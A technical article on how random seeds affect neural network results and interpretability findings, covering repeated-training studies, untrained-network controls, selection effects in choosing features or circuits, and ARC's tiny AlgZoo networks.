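Training a network again from a new seed shows most directly which of its properties came from chance. The architecture, data and settings stay the same, so any difference must come from the random choices. Researchers have done this with groups of ten to 60,000 networks. Two of their results seem to contradict each other, because the differences between runs nearly vanish on fresh data in one, while networks with almost the same test score differ enormously on a second test in the other.

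### Luck in test scores

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The best scored above 95%, 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

To find out whether the top runs were really better networks, Jordan split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. The single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

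Jordan also estimated how much the networks differ in accuracy on all images of this kind, not only the 10,000 in the test set:

1. For each test image i, find ε_i, the share of runs that get it wrong.
2. If a network's error on one image has no bearing on its errors on others, the variance of the test error is the sum of ε_i(1 − ε_i) over all n images, divided by n².
3. Subtract this from the variance of the actual scores. Unrelated errors average out over enough images, so only the excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), reflects real differences in accuracy.

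Step 2 predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. The excess corresponds to real differences between the networks with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. With this much test noise, the best of 60,000 equally good networks should score about 95.0%, so noise alone is enough to explain the top score.

If each network had been tested on its own random set of images, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. The actual spread is smaller because all the networks were tested on the same images, and an image that every network gets right adds no variation. For two-class tasks, Jordan derives that the variance of the test score is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. This rule assumes that if 30% of runs put each of a set of images in a class, about 30% of those images belong there. It closely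 predicted the spread on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. Someone with a single trained network can use the rule because it needs only the error rate and n. For a 6% error rate on 10,000 examples, it gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, provided that real differences between runs are small.

Single answers are much less stable than overall accuracy, because chance differences on thousands of images average out in the overall figure. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, so if two networks are trained from different seeds, there is about a 46% chance that one classifies it correctly and the other doesn't. A correct answer on that image therefore depends mostly on which parameters training happened to produce, and a researcher who looked for the reason behind it might find nothing that carries over to another seed.

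Some kinds of training do produce real differences in quality between runs. When Jordan stopped training the image classifier after only four epochs, the runs that did well on one half of the test images also tended to do well on the other. Jordan found a similar contrast between two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning (further training) each one 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

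| Network | Runs | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Estimated real standard deviation (points) | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The last column also shows roughly how much of a run's lead over the average should remain on new examples. A BERT-large run that scores four points above average should stay about 3.4 points ahead, while a fully trained image classifier that leads by 0.6 points should stay about 0.03 points ahead.

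These figures help show whether choosing a seed is worthwhile. Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting, especially with pretrained language models. This makes sense for BERT-large, but for the image classifier, tuning would only fit the seed to the test images.

Picard concluded from the CIFAR-10 scan that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread of scores stopped narrowing once training had converged. Jordan's results suggest a different reading, since scores can stay spread out even when the seeds that score best on one set of images would not score best on another. But Picard's networks were less accurate than Jordan's and were trained less, so some of the spread in their scores may reflect real differences between the networks.

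Picard also trained three pretrained networks on ImageNet, using 50 seeds for each. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points, depending on the network. All the runs for a given network started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so the experiment can't measure the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

### Same score, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

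On MNLI, the standard dataset for this task, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

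Sampling noise in the evaluation can't produce a spread this large, because even with only 100 test pairs its standard deviation would be at most five points.

The large differences between networks appeared mainly in some of the sentence pairs where the words overlap but the meaning changes. Nearly all the networks did well when the shortcut "same words, so yes" gave the right answer. All of them scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences such as "the student was stopped by the doctor", where the shortcut leads to the wrong conclusion that the student stopped the doctor. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit the training data about equally well, so the seed determines which one a network reaches.

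*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found two groups among the same 100 networks. The groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights, and dividing the networks by their accuracy on these word-overlap pairs gives essentially the same two groups. One group relies on syntax and does relatively well, while the other treats a sentence much like an unordered set of words.

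### Why both results can be true

Jordan and McCoy and colleagues used different kinds of test data. Jordan's two halves of test images came from the same source, so comparing them showed whether a network's lead on one half carried over to the other. McCoy and colleagues used HANS, which contains sentence pairs that are rare in ordinary data and can reveal differences between networks that the standard test hardly measures.

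Suppose some networks follow the shortcut and others follow the correct rule, and the two rules disagree on one ordinary example in 5,000. On the 9,815 MNLI questions, that is about two answers, or 0.02 percentage points. A range of 1.2 points over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so the variation between runs would hide the difference between the rules. On a test made up entirely of examples where they disagree, the shortcut would score 0% and the correct rule 100%.

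Choosing the network with the best standard score would therefore do little to select the correct rule. If half of the networks followed each rule, picking the top scorer out of 100 would raise the chance of getting the correct rule only from 50% to about 55%. The chosen network's rule would still be largely a matter of chance, but it would affect the output for every input where the rules disagree.

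Jordan's experiments support this account. Jordan trained an image classifier on ImageNet 1,000 times and estimated that the real standard deviation between runs was 0.034 points on photographs like those used for training, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 (a new test set meant to match the original), and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The differences between runs were large only on test sets that departed clearly from the training data, and Jordan doesn't know why.

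Testing on a fresh sample of ordinary inputs can show that a network's score depended on a lucky choice of test inputs, but it gives only weak evidence about whether two networks follow the same rule. To find that out, a researcher needs inputs for which the possible rules give different answers.

### Repeated training of language models

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the whole pretraining of small language models from the Pythia family. The study covered ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed controlled both the starting weights and how the training program grouped text into batches.

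Models of the same size trained with different seeds mostly had similar accuracy, but they were less consistent in their individual answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For two science question sets, kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If four answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same one 62.5% of the time.

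The fine-tuned BERT networks agreed much more often. Their agreement on 93.1% of questions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9 if the three possible answers are equally common. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that repeating BERT's pretraining would produce even more variation.

Two of the 50 Pythia runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy, meaning they were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. That is a reason to look for a cause in their training, even though one or two outliers among 50 runs would not be surprising on their own.

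Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this reflects unreliable tests, some of them small, rather than real differences between the models. Jordan's method could partly check this by comparing the spread of scores with the spread that unrelated errors would produce.

### What differs inside the networks

Networks can behave similarly but work differently inside. Madhyastha and Jain trained text classifiers from ten seeds each and compared which parts of the input seemed most important to their decisions (*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, 2019). On average, 40–60% of these parts differed between seeds. In one example, two networks confidently and correctly classified a text's sentiment but gave most of their attention to completely different words.

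Some internal differences are only differences in labelling. The attention heads in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Eight heads can be arranged in 40,320 equivalent ways, so there is no reason to expect the third head in a layer to do the same job in two networks. The order of a network's layers affects what it computes, so it is a more meaningful difference if a mechanism appears in a different layer after retraining.

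Trott therefore proposes five ways that mechanisms in two models might correspond: they might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other parts in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of the space of weights. In his study of heads that attend to the preceding word, timing was much more consistent than position. The growth of this attention during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models tended to develop it slightly earlier and more strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job in every model.

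Biderman and colleagues describe a study by Rivière and Trott (2025) of how models work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. The attention heads most responsible for this were in different layers depending on the training seed. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron in one layer is usually too specific to be a scientific finding about language models. They prefer descriptions that stay true across training runs.

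Someone working on a particular network, however, needs to know where a head is to switch it off or monitor it. An explanation of that network should therefore include the head's location and make clear that it might have been different if the network had been trained with another seed.

#### Arbitrary choices within one algorithm

An ordered mechanism can contain many arbitrary details, as in a network that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 113. Earlier work found that small networks can learn to do this with trigonometry, representing each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, where the frequency k is a whole number. Any frequency from 1 to 56 works equally well.

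A short argument shows that the frequencies must differ between seeds:

1. Multiply every number by the same non-zero factor and keep the remainder after division by 113. All the additions remain correct.
2. This relabelling turns one frequency into another. Because 113 is prime, the right factor can turn any frequency into any other.
3. Random starting weights and a random choice of training examples don't favour any labelling.
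4. Over many seeds, training must therefore use every frequency equally often.

If a network uses five frequencies, there are about 3.8 million possible sets, so identifying its set takes about 22 bits. An explanation can account for the trigonometry and for why the network needs some frequencies, but which ones it uses is a matter of chance.

Other details are more likely to recur across seeds because they come from the mathematics of the task. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained a network to combine rearrangements of four objects, using a method that penalises long connections to make the network easier to read. The network used nine active units to represent each rearrangement. This matched an earlier proposal by Chughtai and colleagues that such networks represent the operations as matrices, in this case three-by-three matrices.

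In a similar network for modular addition, Liu and colleagues found three groups of units whose separate predictions the network seemed to combine into an answer. Removing any one group reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A researcher who found only one group could have correctly described how it represents numbers but missed how the network reaches its answers.

#### Different routes through training

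How much the seed matters also depends on the training setup. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks from 40 seeds on each of several tasks. They tracked 14 summary measures of the weights during training and used a statistical model to divide each run into stages. Networks learning modular addition went through different sequences of stages, and some succeeded thousands of epochs earlier than others. All 40 runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-100 went through the same sequence.

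Hu and colleagues showed that the task did not cause this contrast. When they removed two standard features that stabilise the training of image classifiers, runs from different seeds began to diverge. Adding stabilising features to the addition network made its training more consistent. A developer can therefore reduce the variation between seeds by changing the architecture or training settings. However, Hu and colleagues compared the routes that training took, and two runs can reach the same algorithm by different routes.

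#### Testing whether two networks use the same algorithm

The BERT networks are fairly good evidence that different seeds can lead to different strategies. Biderman and colleagues cite further cases, including one in which Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how each model behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar internally to the other network as to its own original. The resulting score is near 1 when similarity can't separate the two networks and near 0 when it separates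 them easily.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they had programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown which approach each one used. The average score was 0.43 between sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

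Sun and Toneva then compared the GPT-2 and Pythia language models on the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva did not compare copies of the same model trained from different seeds, but their method could be useful for that.

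Comparisons between retrained networks also have to allow for randomness in the interpretation tool. Sparse autoencoders trained on one language model with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. If autoencoders trained on two different models also share 30%, that doesn't show that the models differ. A researcher should first train several autoencoders on one model to measure how much they differ.

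### What retraining can and cannot show

Retraining shows how typical a network is. If a mechanism appears in all ten runs, it is probably common for that architecture, data and training method. If it appears in one network and none of nine others, it is less common, but ten runs are too few to show that it is rare. A mechanism that appears in 28% of all runs would still be absent from nine new ones about 5% of the time. With 99 new runs, the same is true of a mechanism that appears in about 3% of all runs.

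A mechanism that does not recur when the network is retrained can still be at work in the network that has it. For example, the BERT run with the best accuracy on swapped sentences scored 66.2%, about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 normally distributed scores should be about 2.5 above, so by this measure the top score is about what 100 runs would be expected to produce, and it needs no special cause in that run's training. But if that network belongs to the group that relies on syntax, it still has a mechanism that helps it answer.

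A researcher can tell from the number of candidates that a search was large enough to find an unusual network, but not whether that network is unusual because of many unrelated details or one organised mechanism. To distinguish these, the researcher has to study the network itself, for example by disabling the proposed mechanism and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted on new inputs.

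Seeing a behaviour again in a retrained network doesn't confirm an explanation of it, because two networks may produce the same answers for different reasons. The behaviour may also come from the architecture or the data rather than anything the network learned, so researchers use untrained networks as controls.

### Should explanations apply to more than one network?

Trott argues that most interpretability research aims for general conclusions, even when it studies only one model. If a paper reports a circuit in GPT-2, readers usually want to know which other models are likely to have it. He thinks researchers need a theory that predicts this from properties such as a model's size, training data and starting weights.

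One objection is that researchers may only want to understand one important model, and then it doesn't matter whether its circuits occur elsewhere. Trott accepts that generalisation is unnecessary in that case, but points out that the field has usually hoped to find universal circuits. Without them, researchers might have to start again with every new model. Another objection is that automated tools could soon find the circuits in each model separately. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe the similarities and differences among those circuits.

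Biderman and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should study the training process itself. An account of that process can apply to every network it produces. Such an account should eventually let developers predict a property before training finishes, intervene if training is going wrong, and design training to produce the properties they want.

One example is neurons that respond to only one class of image. They looked promising for interpretability because they were easy to understand, but later research found that they reduced performance and were left over from an early stage of training. Someone who studied only the finished network could have described these neurons accurately but misunderstood their importance.

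The main practical objection is that large models are rarely trained twice. Trott agrees that most models have no published seeds or checkpoints from different stages of training. He replies that this makes generalisation harder to study but no less important, and that researchers can start with open families such as Pythia. Some studies also need only some of this data. Comparing where heads are located, for example, doesn't require checkpoints from earlier in training.

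This is a good argument for studying small models, but it doesn't establish how far the results apply to large ones. van der Wal and colleagues found similar trends across their five sizes and suggest that small models can be used to predict how larger ones develop. Their outliers are a reason for some caution, because both occurred at 410 million parameters and none occurred in the 40 runs of smaller models. They mention an earlier set of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its checkpoints are not public.

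Developers of large models could repeat only the last stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT. This takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, and their results show that even repeating this stage alone can change which rule a network follows. But developers wouldn't learn how much the network's behavior depends on the pretraining seed.

Biderman and colleagues also respond to the view that safety work can't wait for a theory of training. They agree that developers often need immediate fixes but argue that repairs made after training tend to be fragile because they don't address why the behaviour arose. Their argument is stronger for people who can still change how a model is trained than for those responsible for a finished model.

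## Untrained networks as a check on explanations

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so researchers use it as a control for interpretability methods. They apply the same method to a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, then compare the results. If the method produces equally convincing explanations for both, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of a mechanism learned in training.

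*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that responded to the people's emotions.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. Many methods compute it from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights should give a different map.

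In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on a network's learned weights and training data. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer with the rest unchanged. They also compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the 2018 study compared the maps by the rank order of their pixels and by two measures of visual similarity. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map can look convincing because it outlines the object, but it can't show what the network has learned.

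Other researchers repeated the tests and reached mixed conclusions. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized. For one of these methods, randomizing only the last layer brought the correlation between the maps close to zero.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains one large object, a correct map and a mere outline may highlight the same pixels. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Because a method can fail the control on one dataset and pass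 it on another, researchers should run the control on the task for which they want an explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several altered versions:

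- All weights random, with the same mean and variance as in each of the trained weight matrices.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment (token) at the model's input and output.
- The original weights from before the first training step.
- The trained model with random noise in place of its input embeddings, so that a word had no consistent representation. This version shows what the score would be by chance.

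Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The language model then read texts with certain words marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

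In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result cited by Heap and colleagues, in which similar scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. They also cite a study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in untrained ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because most concepts are rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare on the board.

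The features found in random models can reflect real structure in the text. Suppose a model's activity is x = Dz, where z lists which of many rare things are present in the text and the matrix D turns that list into a shorter list of numbers. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the direction that represents each thing but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder can in principle still recover z. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in small simulations that random layers with nonlinear units preserve this sparse structure, and may even strengthen it. They leave open how much this explains the results in language models.

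A feature that responds to one particular word can therefore have an accurate description even in a random network. The description's accuracy reflects structure in the text that the network has passed on, rather than luck or anything learned. A description that fails the control can still be true, but it can't support a claim about training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks with another measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not grow with depth. They stress that trained models may well contain features that random ones lack, and that the average description score doesn't reveal them.

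The comparison also depends on how the random weights are chosen. On several measures, the randomized versions that kept the scale of the trained weights were closer to the trained model than the version saved before the first training step. A large difference between a trained and an untrained network can therefore partly reflect the scale of the weights rather than anything they encode.

### Random parts in the interpretation tool

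Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activity. In separate versions, they fixed the encoder at random values, fixed the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start.

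Most of the tests used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features. The descriptions for the version with limited movement scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. On a test of editing single facts without disturbing others, the limited version scored 0.78 and the fully trained one scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

Directions can still learn a lot when their movement is limited. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions at this layer, so two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, and even the best of 73,728 random directions should reach only about 0.09 with a given target. But a direction that moves as far as the limit allows can reach at least 0.6 with almost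 any target. This version is therefore far from random, and its good scores are weak evidence that random directions suffice.

The fully fixed versions are a stricter control, and their results were more mixed:

- With another type of autoencoder, the fixed versions accounted for 58% (decoder) and 60% (encoder) of the variance in the model's activity, against 85% after full training.
- With a fixed decoder, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62.
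- With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7.
- When the researchers picked the single best feature for recognising a concept such as positive sentiment, the fixed decoder matched full training at 0.70, and the fixed encoder reached 0.65.

Fixed random parts came closer to passing the last test than any other, and that was also the test where the researchers searched for the best feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. They present the results as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

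### The interpreter's own search

A researcher who looks through many features and reports the best match is running a search, in addition to any search that produced the network. Suppose someone has 300 sentences labelled positive or negative and looks for a feature whose activity correlates with the labels. Even if no feature has anything to do with sentiment, the correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√300, or 0.058. Among 73,728 independent features, the expected highest correlation is 0.25, which is 4.3 standard deviations above zero. About 3,700 features would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

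Many features in a real autoencoder resemble one another, so there are fewer independent chances of a high correlation. But even among 1,000 independent features, the highest correlation expected by chance is 0.19. The researcher can correct for the number of features, which raises the threshold to a correlation of about 0.29, or retest the best feature on another 300 sentences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an analysis of 300 film reviews using a BERT language model with random weights. Without correction for multiple tests, the analysis found many apparent links between activity across the model's layers and the sentiment of the text. According to the paper, standard corrections should remove these links. However, a simple classifier trained on the same activity predicted sentiment better than chance on reviews it had not been trained on. A random network still passes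 on some information about which words a review contains, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove that information. Researchers therefore need to correct for chance findings and also compare the trained model with a random network, to account for information that was present before training.

The two checks work best together. If the researcher chose the best of 73,728 features in the trained network, the fair comparison is with the best of 73,728 features in each random network, not with a typical feature.

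### Many circuits for one network

Testing on fresh inputs cannot distinguish between explanations that fit every input equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They removed units and connections in every possible combination and tested each remaining network on its own.

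They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for units that behaved like the steps of each. To test a match, they changed a unit's activity and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

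Picking one of 45,500 explanations can involve up to 15.5 bits of selection by the interpreter. A circuit that matches XOR perfectly provides only 4 bits of evidence, because XOR has four input cases and a circuit with random answers would match all of them one time in 16. Searching every combination of the network's 18 connections can involve up to 18 bits of selection, so a perfect match alone is weak evidence about which parts of the network compute XOR.

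As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

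In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one circuit. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that correctly predicts the effects of altering the network may be good enough, even if others would do as well. Similarly, physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. That is reasonable for someone who only needs predictions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to switch off the part responsible for a behaviour, since two circuits can contain different parts.

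These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. They argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### Reporting the search

Readers can allow for a search only if they know it took place. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as the result of estimating each component's importance from a sample of inputs, then keeping the components that pass some threshold. Another sample or threshold could give another circuit, but papers seldom report how much their circuit would change.

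*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should also report how large the remaining errors are and how the result varies across seeds and datasets. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper attributes this problem to two causes. The method may allow too many kinds of explanation, which researchers can restrict, or the network may contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, which only more targeted interventions can separate.

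Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a fair example of disclosure in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data from ten seeds and, in the main text, reported the seed that recognised each concept best. They explain that their theorems concern whether suitable features can exist, and that one good seed is enough to illustrate this. An appendix lists the ten seeds, gives the mean and standard deviation across them, and states that the seed can substantially affect the quality of the results, although the overall trends are the same.

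The best of ten runs can support a claim about what is possible, but the averages are a better guide to what a single training run will give. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction themselves. When they studied how features relate to one another, they pooled all the seeds instead of choosing the best.

The choice of test examples can also make an explanation look more accurate than it is. A short rule describing which tokens activate a feature associated with the letter "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample with fixed numbers of examples of each kind. The same rule scored 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where most tokens don't activate the feature.

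### Why random weights are not a chance level

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) compared language models with brain recordings and found that an untrained network can score well above chance. Parra trained 25 small models, five on simple English stories and 20 on computer code in four forms. For each model, Parra fitted a regression to predict people's brain responses to text from the model's internal activity. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over all 12 layers.

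| Brain dataset | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Code-trained models reach a correlation of 0.266, while models with random weights reach 0.274. Much of the score comes from how the model splits text into tokens, the architecture and the fitted regression, so comparing it with zero would overstate the effect of training. Parra therefore calls the random models "a matched reference for what training adds" and warns that they are not a chance level.

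Parra chose the average over layers before seeing the scores, to avoid picking a favourable layer. On the first dataset, the advantage of English over code was 0.053 by this measure, whereas the most favourable layer would have given 0.079. All five English models beat all three random ones on the first two datasets, but with so few random models, the advantage over random weights was not statistically significant after correction for the 12 comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that, in one common test, the smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20.

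### A control that matches the selection

A random-weight network shows what the architecture gives without training, but not what a network would look like if a search had selected it and it had no further structure. For example, the best of a million random 1,024-entry tables, described earlier, has 57.6% yeses, which would look extraordinary next to a few ordinary random tables. It should be compared with the winners of other searches through a million random tables, and among those it is typical.

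A selection-matched control for a network would need four things:

- Candidates with the same architecture and any structure already identified, but otherwise random. In the 100-bit circuit, for example, the control must also depend on only ten bits.
- A search through as many candidates as the original, using the same score on the same inputs.
- A target with no rule behind it, so that a good score can come only from fitting individual cases.
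- The same search by the interpreter in each control network, including the number of features or circuits tried.

If an explanation is no better in the original network than in these controls, selection is enough to account for it. If it is clearly better and still predicts behaviour on inputs that neither search used, luck is unlikely to be the reason.

This is practical when the selection was among complete training runs of a small network. A researcher who has kept all 1,000 runs can divide them into 100 groups of ten and study the winner of each group to see how choosing the best of ten affects any property of interest. To see the effect of choosing the best of 1,000, the researcher would have to repeat the whole search. Twenty repetitions would take 20,000 runs, which is only twice as many as in Picard's scan of seeds but far too many for a large language model. These controls address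 only the choice among runs, because each run is still trained on a real task.

It is harder to match the amount of selection in a single training run. Guess and check is far too slow to do this. Training on shuffled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did, comes closer, because gradient descent then has to fit labels that follow no rule.

Fitting shuffled labels, however, can take more selection than fitting the true ones. Fitting 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits of selection, and a network that learns a simple rule for the true labels may need far fewer. A researcher could reduce this excess by shuffling only as many labels as the original search could have fitted by chance, but that number is unknown. The images also keep their own regularities, so the network may still develop detectors for edges or colours. Language models are harder to test this way because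 each next word serves as both data and label, so shuffling the words removes most of the structure in the text as well as the rule that connects it to the next word.

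## Tiny networks analysed in full

In a network with only a few dozen parameters, researchers can try to work out which weights its behaviour depends on and which could have had other values without changing it. ARC's AlgZoo collection, released in 2026, contains trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

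These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a few hidden values between steps. The hidden values h start at zero. At each step, the network combines them with the next number x and replaces any negative result with zero:

h ← ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

After the network reads the last number, another set of weights, W_oh, turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with m hidden units that reads n numbers therefore has m + m² + mn parameters. The input numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ARC also used what it learned to build more accurate networks by hand.

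| Hidden units | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) |

### Two numbers and ten parameters

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the position of x₁ minus the score for the position of x₀. The network is correct if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

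ARC's argument relies on Δ being piecewise linear. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge Δ is a fixed multiple of x₀ minus a fixed multiple of x₁. Written out, the argument is:

1. Rescale the hidden units so that their input weights are +1 and −1, and adjust the other weights to keep the outputs the same. After the first number, only the first unit is active if x₀ is positive, and only the second if x₀ is negative.
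2. In the trained network, the two units feed back into themselves with negative weights, −a and −d, where a and d are at most 1. They feed into each other with positive weights, b and c, which are at least 1. If x₀ is positive, the units therefore end at ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀) and ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁).
3. The output weights make Δ equal to −p times the first unit plus q times the second, where p and q are positive.
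4. If x₁ is below a·x₀, only the second unit is active and Δ is positive. If x₁ is above c·x₀, only the first is active and Δ is negative. Both answers are right, whatever the exact weights.
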